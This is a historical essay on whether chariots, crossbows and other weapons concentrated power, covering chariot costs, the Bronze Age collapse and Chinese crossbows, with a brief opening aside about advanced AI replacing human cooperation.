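# Chariots, crossbows and cannon: when new weapons concentrated power, and what this suggests about advanced AI

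## What does it mean for a weapon to concentrate power?

Writers on war and politics have long argued that a society's weapons help determine who governs it. They usually claim that power stays with the few when only they can afford the weapons, and spreads when many people can. The war chariot, the crossbow and the siege cannon are good tests of this argument because historians have credited each of them with changing who held power.

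The war chariot, a light horse-drawn vehicle that carried a driver and a fighting man, mattered most in the second millennium BC. In Egypt, western Asia and Shang China, the fighting man was an archer who shot from the vehicle, while in Greece he carried a spear and got down to use it.

The crossbow is a bow fixed across a stock, with a catch that holds the drawn string until the shooter releases it. Chinese armies used it more than two thousand years ago, and it became a common weapon in medieval Europe. The Church banned it in 1139 as too lethal for Christians to use against one another. In *The Pursuit of Power*, the historian William McNeill treats the ban as an early landmark in a thousand years of military change.

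Siege cannon were heavy gunpowder artillery that could break stone walls, and they did so effectively in Europe from about the 1430s. Castles that had once held out for months became much harder to defend, which made it much harder for their lords to stay independent.

### Within a country and between countries

A weapon can concentrate power within a country, which means that fewer people there control its armed force. It can also concentrate power between countries, which means that fewer states, or only one, can defeat the rest.

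George Orwell, in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), distinguished two trends. He wrote that every development in military technique since the rifle had favoured the state over the individual, and the industrialised country over the backward one. His examples illustrate both trends, since a bombing plane is beyond the means of private citizens and most governments. He counted five states able to wage war on the grand scale in 1939 and three in 1945, and thought there might eventually be only two.

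A weapon can put power in few hands within a society and still divide it among many small lordships, as castles did in medieval Europe. According to the American historian Carroll Quigley (1983), in *Introduction to Weapons Systems and Political Stability*, the supreme weapons in Europe around AD 1100 were the armoured knight and the castle, and fewer than one man in a hundred could afford either. A small class therefore controlled armed force within society. But a castle is a defensive weapon, so its owner could defy his king as well as his peasants. Quigley defines defensive superiority as the ability to say "No" to an order and to sustain the refusal. Where many lords had that ability, political units shrank, until in parts of Europe around AD 1000 private authority had almost entirely replaced public authority.

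The French armies of the 1790s and 1800s are a case of the opposite kind. Quigley counts their victories as wins for armed citizens over professional troops, and with those armies one state overran much of the continent. The musket was by then a weapon for large numbers of ordinary men, yet for some years it helped to concentrate power between countries. (Napoleon was also no democrat, which is awkward for anyone who expects muskets to bring popular rule quickly.)

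Quigley argues that the size of states depends mostly on whether attack or defence is stronger, while the distribution of power within them depends mostly on how costly and difficult the best weapons are. He admits that the division is not clean, because rising costs can reduce the number of states able to fight as well as the number of citizens. Almost any group could make stone weapons, fewer could make steel ones, and very few can make nuclear weapons.

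### Price, numbers and training

About ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Orwell wrote that the most urgent question about the new bomb was how hard it was to make. He argued that, as a general rule, despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombing planes inherently tyrannical, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades inherently democratic. He counted the musket as democratic because workshops almost anywhere could produce it. The breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but scores of countries could make it and it was easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence. He thought that if the atomic bomb had been as easy to make as a bicycle, it might have led to barbarism, or it might have ended the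 centralised police state.

Orwell expected exceptions to his rule. He also wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it", a condition that later users of the rule tend to omit. He did not consider how long it takes to learn to use a weapon.

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the Polish-born sociologist Stanislav Andreski started from the premise that military organisation shapes society mainly by distributing "naked power", the ability to use violence (quoted in Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski*, 2005). He measured that distribution by the military participation ratio, the share of a population that serves, or can serve, as soldiers. He argued that when equipment becomes more expensive, the ratio tends to fall and the privileges of those who still fight tend to grow. He estimated that equipping one knight took a whole village's income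 for a year.

*The economics of early social stratification* (Rowthorn, Guzmán and Rodríguez-Sickert, 2009) includes three of Andreski's historical examples. The early Persian empire relied on large numbers of freemen who fought on foot with bows and long spears and wore little armour. The Sassanid dynasty, which took power in the third century AD, introduced heavy armour and other costly equipment. According to Andreski, the freemen then disappeared, a smaller nobility became more privileged and the peasants fell into harsh servitude. Something similar happened in Poland as heavily armed horsemen became the core of its army. In England, the Norman conquest introduced heavy cavalry and sharpened inequality, but the longbow, which was cheap and very effective, later brought commoners back into war, and serfdom faded.

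These are before-and-after comparisons, and other things changed in the same centuries. The Black Death, for example, made English labour scarce, which gave peasants bargaining power unrelated to archery. Andreski's many cases make the pattern hard to dismiss, but they do not show that the weapons caused it.

Quigley added training time. He calls a weapon "amateur" if it is cheap and easy to use, and "specialist" if it is expensive and difficult to use. Unusually for this literature, he specifies how cheap and how easy. An ordinary man must be able to buy an amateur weapon with no more than a year's savings and become adept with it in weeks or months. He places the golden age of amateur weapons in the United States around 1880, when a Winchester rifle or a Colt revolver cost not much more than a hundred dollars and, he claims, no government could obtain anything better. That is true of weapons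 one man can carry, but governments in 1880 also had steel artillery and armoured warships, which ordinary people could not afford.

The three versions agree about tanks and stone axes but disagree about weapons that are cheap to buy and hard to master, or the reverse. A longbow costs little, so Orwell calls it democratic and Andreski credits it with widening military service, but it fails Quigley's second test because an archer needed years of practice to draw a heavy one well. Orwell and Quigley also disagree about the early musket. Orwell thought it simple enough to have made the American and French revolutions possible, whereas Quigley holds that guns stayed expensive and difficult to use for more than four hundred years after 1350, and dates the amateur period only from about 1780. The crossbow is another mixed case, since it is more elaborate than a plain bow but takes far less time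 to master.

### What a surplus can buy

An invented example illustrates the arithmetic behind all three versions. A society of 100,000 people produces a surplus of 10,000 units a year after feeding everyone, and spends all of it on arming people. If it costs 1 unit to equip and maintain one fighter, the society can arm 10,000 people, or 10% of the population. If it costs 50 units, the same surplus can arm only 200 people, or 0.2%.

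However, those 200 gain no advantage from a weapon just because it is expensive. If strength simply adds up, they can match 10,000 people with the cheap weapon only if each of them is as strong as fifty opponents. An expensive weapon that doesn't make them that strong is a bad purchase. Orwell's rule accounts for this by applying only to the "dominant" weapon.

Rowthorn and colleagues built a fuller model on the same lines, and it also explains why the privileges of the few should grow. They assume two hereditary classes: warriors, who own the land and do all the fighting, and peasants, who work it. The warriors take a fixed share of the harvest. For both classes to keep their numbers steady, the average member of each must be able to afford to raise one child, and a warrior's child costs more because it needs arms and training. Warriors must therefore have higher incomes, in proportion to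 that extra cost. Write *s* for the warriors' share of the harvest and *c* for the cost of a warrior's child divided by the cost of a peasant's. Then:

warriors per peasant = *s* / (1 − *s*) × 1 / *c*

Doubling *c* halves the number of warriors per peasant and doubles a warrior's average income relative to a peasant's, which is Andreski's pattern. In the model, as with the factor of fifty above, a society with a warrior class is stronger than one with a peasant militia only if specialist arms are effective enough or warriors are cheap enough.

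The people who fight often don't own their weapons, though both the example and the model assume they do. A ruler might collect the entire surplus in tax, buy the 10,000 cheap weapons, lock them in an arsenal and hire men to carry them. One person in ten would still be under arms, but the ruler would decide which ones. Likewise, the 200 expensive weapons might belong to 200 quarrelling lords or all to one king. Weapons and Warfare, a military-history website, describes some societies that sorted citizens into classes by property and required the richer ones to buy the arms set for their class, and others in which a central government issued the arms and hired the troops. Andreski allowed for fighters and owners being different people. As Liberty and Power explains, his ruling group consists of those who control military power, who may be aristocrats or financiers and need not command troops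 themselves.

Owning weapons does not guarantee power either, because the men hired to use them can desert or turn on their employer. A ruler who needs 10,000 men has to keep 10,000 people reasonably content. *The Perils of Modern Arms*, by the political scientist Jacob Hariri and the economist Asger Wingender, describes how this is supposed to have worked in western Europe. Muskets took little training and did most damage in volleys, so winning wars required large armies, and rulers granted legal rights and representation in return for taxes and conscripts. In this account, ordinary people gain influence because the ruler needs them, rather than because they can rebel, as in Orwell's.

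Hariri and Wingender argue, partly from statistical tests, that later weapons let a government do without a mass army and let a small loyal force hold off a large unarmed crowd. Tanks and aircraft cost far more apiece than muskets but destroy more per dollar and per soldier. Orwell's rule, which is based on the price of a single weapon, would have missed half of this.

### Five questions to ask of any weapon

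Price, numbers, training and ownership can each point a different way for the same weapon, so it is safer to ask about them separately.

1. **Who could obtain the weapon?** The answer depends on price, but also on materials, skilled makers and the law, and the buyer may not be the user.

2. **How many people had to cooperate to use it?** This includes the people who supply, repair and pay for the weapon as well as those who fight with it. It is also the question on which advanced AI might differ most from earlier weapons, if machines can do work for which rulers have always needed people.

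3. **Who was displaced?** A king who takes power from his nobles has concentrated it, even if the peasants notice little difference.

4. **How long did the advantage last?** Dates matter here because the theory is loose about them. Quigley's chronology has specialist weapons arriving in 3000 BC and authoritarian politics in 2500 BC, then amateur weapons in AD 1780 and democratic politics in 1830. With delays of 50 to 500 years allowed, a historian can pair almost any weapon with some later change of regime.

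5. **What ended it?** Opponents may have found the "answer" that Orwell had in mind, such as a new fortification or a new way of fighting. The weapon may have spread, along with the skill to use it, from its first users to their rivals, a process known as diffusion. Or its owners may have lost the income that paid for it. Quigley thinks this last happened in Greece, where trade had paid for chariots and castles for almost five hundred years. When the trade stopped in the twelfth century BC, the Greeks went back to fighting on foot.

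## Did chariots create a ruling class, and how did it lose its advantage?

In his remark about Greece, Quigley assumes that chariots belonged to men who could afford them, and that these men ruled because they had them. Some earlier historians of the Near East went further and claimed that charioteers arrived from outside, conquered the settled peoples and became their nobility. In both accounts, the ruling class owed its power to chariots. To test them, we need to know what a chariot cost, who paid for it and who held power before chariots arrived.

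### How the chariot worked and what it cost

Armies used wheeled vehicles long before the chariot. Sumerian artists of the third millennium BC depicted four-wheeled war wagons pulled by onagers, a kind of wild ass, but solid wheels made these wagons slow and clumsy. A spoked wheel, with a thin wooden rim and four to eight spokes, weighs much less than a solid one and is still stiff enough to carry two men. With two such wheels, an axle and a floor with a waist-high guard, craftsmen could build a vehicle that a pair of small horses could pull at a gallop. Modern replicas of Egyptian chariots weigh 30 to 40 kg, light enough for one man to lift.

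The horses ran on either side of a central pole. The driver controlled them with reins and bits, so his companion had both hands free for a bow. This was often a composite bow, which had a wooden core with horn glued to the side facing the archer and sinew glued to the side facing the target. Horn withstands compression and sinew withstands stretching, so the bow can store more energy than a plain wooden one of the same length. A crew could drive within range of foot soldiers, shoot, and turn away before the soldiers reached them.

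The crew needed open, level ground, since rocks broke wheels and one wounded horse could stop the vehicle. They also needed a lot of supplies, skilled labour and training. A horse of about 325 kg eats roughly 2% of its weight in dry feed each day, so a pair gets through nearly 5 tonnes a year, in peace as well as in war. Egyptian wheelwrights had to import elm and birch bark. A composite bow could take a year or more to make because the glue dried slowly. Kikkuli, a horse trainer from the Syrian kingdom of Mitanni who worked for the Hittites of Anatolia, wrote a conditioning programme for chariot horses that lasted about six months, with daily runs, feeds and washing. The men also needed long practice to shoot accurately from a bouncing floor.

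Few chariot prices survive. In an Egyptian school text from the late thirteenth century BC, a young charioteer pays eight deben for a chariot and its pole. If the deben are of silver, that is about 730 grams, or roughly six years' pay for a skilled workman who cut the royal tombs. In the biblical Book of Kings, which scribes compiled much later, a chariot from Egypt costs 600 shekels, nearly 7 kg of silver. The Egyptian text is a satire and the biblical passage is part of a boast about Solomon's wealth, so neither is good evidence of a market price. But even the lower figure is more than one year's savings, Quigley's limit for an amateur weapon, and it leaves out the horses.

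### The earliest chariots

The oldest known chariot remains come from burials of the Sintashta culture, which lived on the steppe just east of the southern Ural Mountains around 2000 BC. Mourners stood the chariots in the graves with their wheels in slots, and the soil sometimes keeps the imprint of the spokes where the wood has rotted. One grave at the Kamennyj Ambar-5 cemetery contained two parallel wheel slots, horse skulls, parts of a bridle and the remains of four people.

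Radiocarbon dating of a human bone from this grave gives a range of 1970–1770 BC, which is too wide to settle whether steppe people had chariots before or after their neighbours to the south. Lindner (2020), in *Chariots in the Eurasian Steppe*, narrowed the range by combining the cemetery's seven radiocarbon dates with the likely order of the burials, which archaeologists infer from changing styles of pottery and bridle. His model gives a 95% probability that the grave dates to 1950–1880 BC. When he treated all the graves as a single group, the range widened to 1950–1820 BC, so the result depends only partly on the inferred order.

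In the Near East, the earliest pictures of vehicles with spoked wheels are on seals from about 1900 BC, found at Kültepe in central Anatolia. The steppe chariots are therefore probably at least as old. Graves with older styles of pottery at Sintashta itself also held spoked wheels, and Lindner concludes that people began building chariots towards the end of the third millennium BC.

Specialists still disagree about where the chariot began. Mary Littauer and Joost Crouwel, two historians of ancient vehicles, argued in 1996 that the Sintashta vehicles were not true chariots because they were too narrow to manoeuvre at speed. Igor Chechushkov and Andrey Epimakhov disputed this in 2018. Ancient DNA has since strengthened the case that the horses came from the steppe, because the domestic lineage that spread across Eurasia from about 2000 BC came from the lower Volga and Don. The DNA evidence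 does not show where people first built chariots.

Chariots were slow to become common in war, and for the history of power this matters more than where they were invented. Anitta, a king in Anatolia in the eighteenth century BC, recorded a force of 1,400 foot soldiers and only 40 teams of horses. Rulers were fielding chariots by the hundred by the fifteenth century BC, more than four hundred years after the burial at Kamennyj Ambar. Forces of that size required something besides the invention, presumably governments rich enough to keep so many horses.

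### Nobles who rode in chariots

The best evidence for a chariot-riding class comes from Mitanni, which dominated northern Syria and northern Mesopotamia in the fifteenth and early fourteenth centuries BC, and from the smaller kingdoms under its rule. Scribes there called the men of this class maryannu. The word adds a Hurrian ending to *márya*, an Indo-Aryan word for a young man. Earlier scholars concluded from such borrowings that Aryan clans had arrived with chariots and founded the kingdom. According to the historian Eva von Dassow (in Cancik-Kirschbaum, Brisch and Eidem, 2014), maryannu fought from chariots while most free men fought on foot. Maryannu owed no labour service and may also have had some protection from creditors.

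Egypt probably adopted the chariot from the Hyksos, rulers of western Asian origin who held the north of the country from about 1650 BC. Egyptian craftsmen lightened it and moved the axle to the back, which made it steadier. During the New Kingdom, when Egypt had an empire in Asia, chariotry became a separate branch of the army, and sculptors showed the king shooting down his enemies from his chariot. Kings of the region often opened their letters to one another with good wishes for the other's household, wives, horses and chariots.

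Chariots reached China much later. The earliest finds there date from about 1250 BC, under the Shang dynasty, whose royal family buried its dead with chariots, horses and drivers. Minor nobles known as *shi* had the right to ride in them. After the Zhou overthrew the Shang around 1046 BC, chariots became plainer and more common. By one estimate, the Shang had one chariot for every thirty foot soldiers, the Zhou one for every ten, and Egypt one for every five.

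This evidence shows that men of high rank fought from chariots, but not that they owed their rank to them. In China they clearly did not, because Shang nobles had been leading armies on foot, with bronze weapons, for generations before they began to ride in chariots.

### The figures from Megiddo and Kadesh

Egyptian scribes left the best-known figures for chariot armies. Around 1457 BC, Thutmose III defeated an alliance of Canaanite and Syrian rulers outside Megiddo, in what is now northern Israel. The account on the temple walls at Karnak lists the booty: 924 chariots, 2,041 horses (besides foals and a few stallions), 202 coats of mail and 502 bows. The Egyptians took 340 prisoners and cut the hands from 83 dead.

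This list is fairly believable, even though a king recording a victory on a temple wall had every reason to exaggerate. Its numbers aren't round, and 2,041 horses are about right for 924 two-horse chariots with some spares. The counts of dead and prisoners are also low, and a king would have been tempted to inflate those. The list gives one chariot to the ruler of Kadesh, one to the ruler of Megiddo, 30 to their allies and the remaining 892 to the army. If each pair of horses ate nearly 5 tonnes a year, the whole force needed about 4,400 tonnes of feed a year, which is a heavy burden for a group of small kingdoms.

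The figures for Kadesh deserve less trust. Ramesses II fought the Hittites near this Syrian city around 1274 BC. His scribes credited the enemy with about 37,000 foot soldiers and 2,500 chariots in a first attack, each carrying three men, followed by another 1,000 chariots later. No Hittite figures survive. Ramesses had reason to exaggerate the enemy's numbers, because he claimed that his army had deserted him and that he had won almost alone, with the help of the god Amun. In fact he failed to take Kadesh, and the Hittites kept it. The scribes gave no total for the Egyptian chariots, so the common claim that more than 5,000 chariots fought in the battle relies on a modern guess.

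The Hittites and their allies could perhaps have assembled 3,500 chariots. These would have needed 7,000 horses, which would have eaten over 16,000 tonnes of feed a year. Historians can safely use the battle of Kadesh as evidence that great kings brought large numbers of chariots to battle, but not to calculate what share of the Hittite population fought in them.

### Who paid for the horses and vehicles?

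Who owned a charioteer's chariot and horses partly determined whether he was an independent noble or closer to a royal officer. Several archives and texts contain evidence about who usually owned them.

Von Dassow rejects the story of Aryan conquerors. Mitanni's language contained only a few Indo-Aryan words, and she finds no sign that anyone in the kingdom spoke the language they came from. Mitanni's enemies had chariots too, so chariots cannot explain its victories over them. The maryannu also appeared after Mitanni, so she considers them a result of the kingdom's creation rather than its cause.

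Her evidence comes mainly from two kingdoms at opposite ends of Mitanni's empire, Alalakh near the Mediterranean and Arraphe in what is now northern Iraq. Officials in both sorted free men into the same four classes. Most were landholders who owed labour and fought on foot. Nobles, who had chariots, ranked above them, and poor men who had lost their land ranked below. The fourth class was made up of specialists, whom the state excused from ordinary labour but conscripted as carpenters, metalworkers, horse trainers or chariot drivers. A noble at Alalakh might therefore ride beside a driver the king had conscripted, in a chariot that conscripted carpenters maintained.

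The tablets from Alalakh also show how the class formed. During the reign of King Niqmepa, in the fifteenth century BC, the administration enrolled selected sons of noble families as maryannu. One tablet records that Niqmepa granted the status to a man named Qabia and his descendants for ever. The king decided who belonged, but he chose largely from families that already had rank, and he could not easily revoke a hereditary status. Von Dassow acknowledges that two archives are limited evidence for a general rule, though she thinks it unlikely that such distant kingdoms arrived at the same four classes by chance.

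State involvement in chariotry is even clearer in the Greek-speaking palaces of the Aegean. At Knossos in Crete, more than a hundred clay tablets each list a man's name with signs for a chariot, horses and body armour, though often one item is missing. On some, the scribe erased the sign for armour and drew a bronze ingot in its place, probably because the palace was giving the man metal instead. Other Knossos tablets record the number of chariot bodies in storage, some not yet assembled. Clerks at Pylos in mainland Greece listed wheels by the pair and marked those no longer fit for use.

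In the Egyptian school text mentioned earlier, the young man gets his place through his grandfather and his horses from the royal stables, but spends his inheritance on the chariot. In China, Zhou kings gave nobles chariots and fittings when appointing them to office, and the nobles proudly recorded these gifts in inscriptions on bronze vessels.

Charioteers probably depended on the palace less than its archives imply, and some may have been much more independent, particularly in the small kingdoms of Syria and Canaan. Clerks listed what the palace owned or was owed, and a landowner who kept two horses on his own estate had no reason to record them. At Alalakh and in Shang China, where the order of events is clearest, noble families existed before the chariots did. Kings then used the chariot to set these families apart and bind them to royal service. Within a country, the palace probably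 gained more from this than the nobles did, because it controlled the workshops and much of the foreign trade. It is hard to identify anyone the chariot displaced. Ordinary landholders at Alalakh kept their land and still went to war on foot.

Chariots did little to give any one state a lasting lead. The Egyptians adopted chariots from the Hyksos and had driven them out by about 1530 BC. Von Dassow observes that a new military technology never stays with a single people for long. By the fourteenth century BC, the Egyptians, Hittites, Assyrians and Babylonians all had chariots, and none could conquer all the others.

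### How much did chariots decide battles?

The historian Robert Drews argued in *The End of the Bronze Age* (1993) that chariots decided battles on open ground from the seventeenth century BC to about 1200 BC. In his view, two chariot forces would drive at each other and shoot, and the side that lost too many horses broke. Foot soldiers escorted the chariots, guarded camps and fought in hills where chariots could not go. If he is right, a king with a few thousand trained men could dominate a large population.

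Littauer and Crouwel were more doubtful. In *Wheeled Vehicles and Ridden Animals in the Ancient Near East* (1979), they accepted that chariots made good moving platforms for archers, but argued that the vehicles were too fragile and the horses too exposed to smash into steady infantry as a tank might. On this view, chariots were most useful against the flank of an enemy line or against men already running away.

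Kadesh offers evidence for both sides. Hittite chariots caught an Egyptian division on the march and scattered it, then lost momentum among the tents of the Egyptian camp. Most of the Hittite infantry apparently stood across the river and took no part, as Drews's theory would predict. But because the chariots succeeded against a marching column, the battle does not show that they could have broken men standing ready in ranks. At Megiddo, the allied rulers left their chariots on the field and fled behind the city walls. Thutmose then took the city only after a seven-month siege, a kind of fighting in which chariots are of little use.

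There is little evidence that chariots defeated prepared infantry, so Littauer and Crouwel's caution seems justified. Kings still needed thousands of men on foot to hold ground, besiege towns and fight in the hills. Alalakh's officials kept enrolling poor men for war even after they had created the maryannu. Andreski's ratio of soldiers to population therefore may not have fallen far in the chariot age, however privileged the charioteers became.

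### The collapse of around 1200 BC

Between about 1220 and 1170 BC, many of the palaces and cities of the eastern Mediterranean were burned or abandoned. Drews attributed this to a change in warfare. In his account, raiders from poorer regions, some of whom had served the palaces as hired foot soldiers, found that large groups of men with javelins could bring down chariot horses. They also carried a long sword that could cut as well as thrust, a type that had reached the region shortly before 1200 BC. Once chariots could no longer protect the palaces, the raiders sacked them.

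If his theory is right, the collapse is a good example of Orwell's "answer" to a dominant weapon. There is some evidence for the kind of army the theory describes. When the pharaoh Merneptah defeated a Libyan invasion around 1208 BC, his scribes counted about 9,000 captured swords but only twelve pairs of horses. Egyptian reliefs from the next generation show invaders on foot with round shields, javelins and long swords.

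However, Merneptah won, and so did Ramesses III, who still had chariots when he fought off the invaders known as the Sea Peoples about thirty years later. No surviving account describes javelin-men destroying a chariot army, and excavated ruins rarely show who burned a palace or how. Drews's argument is tactically plausible, but the invaders lost the best-documented battles of the period.

Most specialists now attribute the Late Bronze Age collapse to a combination of causes. Devereaux (2026), in *Collections*, reviews them and stresses how uneven the destruction was. Nearly all the Greek palaces fell between about 1200 and 1180 BC, and the Hittite empire was gone by about 1170. Sidon and Byblos, on the coast of modern Lebanon, survived and stayed important. Assyria shrank without collapsing, and Egypt held together but lost its power abroad.

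Climate explains part of this pattern. Tree rings and other records indicate unusually dry years, especially in the 1190s. Drought does more damage where farmers depend on rain, as in Greece and Anatolia, than where they irrigate from great rivers, as in Egypt and southern Mesopotamia. Assyria fits this explanation less well, because it survived even though much of its farmland depended on rain. Drews's theory explains the pattern less well than climate does, since Egypt and Babylonia also relied on chariots and should have been just as vulnerable to men with javelins.

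Devereaux also describes how trouble could spread from one kingdom to another. States had been spending heavily on armies and fortifications, which left them less to fall back on when harvests failed. Their rulers depended on foreign trade for the copper and tin in bronze, and for the luxuries that kept their aristocrats loyal. When one state fell, its neighbours lost supplies and faced refugees and raiders. He dismisses the older theory that Dorians invaded Greece, because the people of the palaces already spoke Greek. He also dismisses the eruption of the Icelandic volcano Hekla as an explanation, because it happened too late.

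This account suggests that charioteers, at least in Greece, could have lost their position without losing a battle to a better weapon. The men on the Knossos tablets needed a palace to supply horses, armour and repairs. When such palaces burned, no one was left to pay the wheelwrights or keep count of the wheels. Quigley similarly attributes the elite's decline to the loss of trade, but this account adds the loss of the administration that turned the income from trade into chariots.

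### From chariots to cavalry

Kings in most of the Near East kept using chariots after 1200 BC, despite whatever the raiders of that time had discovered. In 853 BC, the Assyrian king Shalmaneser III fought a coalition of Syrian and neighbouring rulers at Qarqar in Syria. His scribes credited three of these rulers with 3,900 chariots. Many historians doubt the largest entry, 2,000 chariots for Ahab of Israel, but the scribes credited the other two with 1,900, about twice as many as Thutmose captured at Megiddo.

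The same scribes counted 1,900 horsemen in the coalition at Qarqar, and cavalry would later replace chariots. Early Assyrian cavalry fought in pairs, much like a chariot crew, with one man holding the reins of both horses while the other used his bow. Once riders learned to control a horse and shoot at the same time, two men and two horses could put two archers into battle, instead of the one they could with a chariot. Riders also needed no wheelwright and could cross broken ground.

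Assyrian chariots meanwhile grew heavier. By the seventh century BC they carried four men behind as many as four horses, and kings relied on them less and less. (Chinese armies gave up chariots later, in the period when they adopted the crossbow.) The change from chariots to cavalry did not give ordinary people military power, because warhorses were still expensive to breed, feed and train. Assyrian officials regularly reported to the king on the horses arriving for his army. Noble drivers lost their privileged position, but the state that supplied the cavalry's horses became stronger.

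### Did iron weapons break the elite's hold?

Another explanation for the end of the Bronze Age elites is that weapons became cheap. Smiths made bronze from copper and about 12% tin, and tin was so rare in the eastern Mediterranean that much of it probably came from Afghanistan. A ruler who controlled the tin trade could control the supply of weapons. Iron ore is common, so once smiths learned to work it, small and poor communities could arm themselves. McNeill and several later writers have argued that this weakened the old rulers.

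The argument about cheap iron applies better to swords and spearheads than to chariots, which were mostly wood and leather. A chariot's largest running cost was its horses. Cheap iron could therefore hurt charioteers only by strengthening the infantry they faced.

Fitzsimmons (2025) tested the political part of this claim statistically in *Blood and Iron*, and summarised the results on the blog Broadstreet. He drew digital maps of political boundaries in the eastern Mediterranean from 1400 to 800 BC, divided the area into grid cells and counted the polities (independent political units) in each cell. He used data on the spread of iron collected by Peter Turchin and colleagues, and treated a region as having adopted iron once iron had replaced 70–80% of bronze weapons and tools.

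He then estimated a two-way fixed effects model, which in its simplest form is:

polities in cell *i* at time *t* = *a*ᵢ + *b*ₜ + *β* × iron in cell *i* at time *t* + controls + error

The term *a*ᵢ accounts for permanent differences between cells, such as mountains, and *b*ₜ accounts for anything that affected all cells at once, such as a region-wide drought. *β* measures the remaining change associated with adopting iron. Suppose a cell goes from two polities to five after adopting iron, while a similar cell without iron goes from two to three. The model attributes the shared increase of one to the period and the other two to iron, a 100% increase on the starting number.

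After controlling for geography, climate and rival military technologies, Fitzsimmons found that iron was associated with more than twice as many polities, and the earlier arrival of bronze with about half as many. The change was far larger in Greece, where he conservatively estimates that the number of polities on the mainland and islands grew fiftyfold.

He proposes four ways iron might have broken up large states. People may have become harder to govern, since skeletons from sites with iron weapons show more violent injuries. Regions that adopted iron fought more wars. Babylon, Assyria and Athens changed rulers more often, although the Athenian list is partly mythical. Finally, iron tools opened new land to farming, so more communities became large enough to defend themselves.

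The main difficulty is that iron spread too late. The Greek palaces had fallen by about 1180 BC and the Hittite empire by about 1170. Erb-Satullo (2019), who reviewed the archaeology of Near Eastern iron, dates its first major expansion to the late second and early first millennium BC, and iron became common in the Aegean only after about 1050. Fitzsimmons himself puts Assyria and Canaan at his threshold in the ninth century and Egypt in about 600, but Egypt had begun to fragment in the eleventh century, when it had little iron. Iron therefore cannot have destroyed the palaces, though it may have kept large states from re-forming in some places or helped small ones to multiply.

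The breakup of states may also have led people to adopt iron, rather than the other way round. Fixed effects don't rule this out, because they remove only a shock that hit every region equally, and the collapse hit regions very unequally. Where it destroyed the palaces that had imported metal and employed smiths, people had more reason to work local ore, and they also lived in smaller political units. Erb-Satullo favours explanations of this general kind, which attribute the adoption of iron to its social and economic setting rather than to the metal's properties alone.

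Fragmentation also didn't last everywhere. Cheaper weapons let a ruler arm more infantry. The maps stop at 800 BC, and over the next century and a half Assyria, which had adopted iron, conquered a larger empire than any Bronze Age state in the region had ruled.

The study counts polities, so it measures how power was divided between countries. The injuries and changes of ruler are only indirect evidence of whether iron also spread power within them. A small kingdom with iron spears could still have a narrow ruling class. Much depended on how people made the metal. Greek and Near Eastern smiths smelted iron in small furnaces that a village could run. Chinese founders cast it, and Wood and Liu (2025) argue that setting up such an industry took the resources of a state. The Han emperors later made the industry an imperial monopoly.

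## Whom did the crossbow make stronger?

A man with a cheap iron spear could not reach an archer who shot from a chariot and drove away, but a man with a crossbow could. After a few days' practice, a farmer or townsman could use one to kill a nobleman who had trained for war since childhood. In China the crossbow helped kings build highly controlling states, and in Europe it mostly helped those who could afford to hire or organise crossbowmen. Nobles lost some of their military importance in both places, but crossbowmen did not become a ruling class in either. Yet if Orwell and Quigley are right about cheap and simple weapons, the crossbow should have given ordinary people more say in government.

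### How the crossbow worked

An archer with an ordinary bow has to hold the string back while he aims, so he can only use a bow he is strong enough to hold. A crossbowman pulls the string back with his arms, his legs or a machine until a catch in the stock holds it. Then he lays a short arrow, called a bolt, in a groove, aims and presses a trigger. He can also wait with the string pulled back, but an archer can hold a heavy bow like this for only a few seconds.

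The disadvantage is that the string usually moves a shorter distance. If the force rises steadily as the string comes back, the bow stores this much energy:

energy = ½ × force at full draw × distance drawn

Rogers (1993), in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War*, puts the average draw weight of a medieval longbow at around 100 pounds. If the archer pulls the string back 26 inches, a crossbow whose string moves only 6 inches needs a draw force of about 430 pounds (100 × 26 ÷ 6) to store the same energy, far more than anyone can pull with his arms. Users of lighter European crossbows put a foot in a stirrup at the front and pulled the string with a hook on their belt, and the heaviest crossbows needed a winch. Chinese makers set the trigger near the back of the stock, so the string moved further and the crossbow could store as much energy with less force.

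Reloading was therefore slow. A skilled longbowman could shoot up to twelve arrows a minute, according to EBSCO's *Battle of Crécy*, and three for every shot from a crossbow, according to a Macmillan history textbook. Crossbowmen who used a winch were even slower. A crossbowman could not defend himself while reloading, so he needed a wall, a large shield or a line of spearmen in front of him. A lone crossbowman could murder a lord from a window, but to beat a lord's army he needed comrades, and someone to position them, feed them and supply them with bolts.

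*The medieval crossbow as surgical instrument* (2012) reports that the crossbow took little practice or strength to use and was accurate to eighty yards, although elite corps often used it on thirteenth-century battlefields.

A crossbowman didn't need much money either. Rogers reports that in the mid-thirteenth century a knight's horses, arms and armour cost about £32, more than ten years' wages for a foot archer. In the early fifteenth century a crossbowman could buy a crossbow, sword, helmet and padded jacket for as little as 15 shillings and 4 pence, about one-fortieth as much. That is about three months' pay even at the archer's earlier wage, so the cheaper kinds of crossbow probably pass both of Quigley's tests for an amateur weapon.

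### From chariot nobles to conscripts in China

In the sixth century BC, China was divided into rival states that were loyal to the Zhou king in little more than name. In each state, noble families held land, kept their own troops and went to war in chariots, while commoners followed on foot. By 200 BC these families had lost their independent power, and armies of conscripted farmers did most of the fighting.

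The change began before crossbows were common. The *Zuo zhuan*, a chronicle usually dated to the fourth century BC, describes a battle in 541 BC between the state of Jin and hill peoples who fought on foot. The ground was too narrow for chariots, so the Jin general Wei Shu ordered his charioteers to get down and fight as infantry. He executed a well-connected officer who refused to stand in the ranks. Jin won the battle.

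The nobles also destroyed one another. In Jin the great families fought until only three still had power, and in 453 BC those three divided the state among themselves. The new rulers had been over-powerful nobles themselves, so they had good reason to keep their own subjects from becoming too powerful. Increasingly, they governed through officials they could dismiss, taxed farmers directly and called them up for war.

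Li, Bevan and colleagues (2014), in *Crossbows and imperial craft organisation*, date the introduction of the trigger-fired crossbow to the Warring States period, 476 to 221 BC. They say it revolutionised warfare because it took less skill and strength to use than a composite bow and shot a heavier arrow further. The order of events suggests that its political effect was more modest. Rulers were already replacing charioteers with conscripts, and the crossbow made those conscripts much more dangerous.

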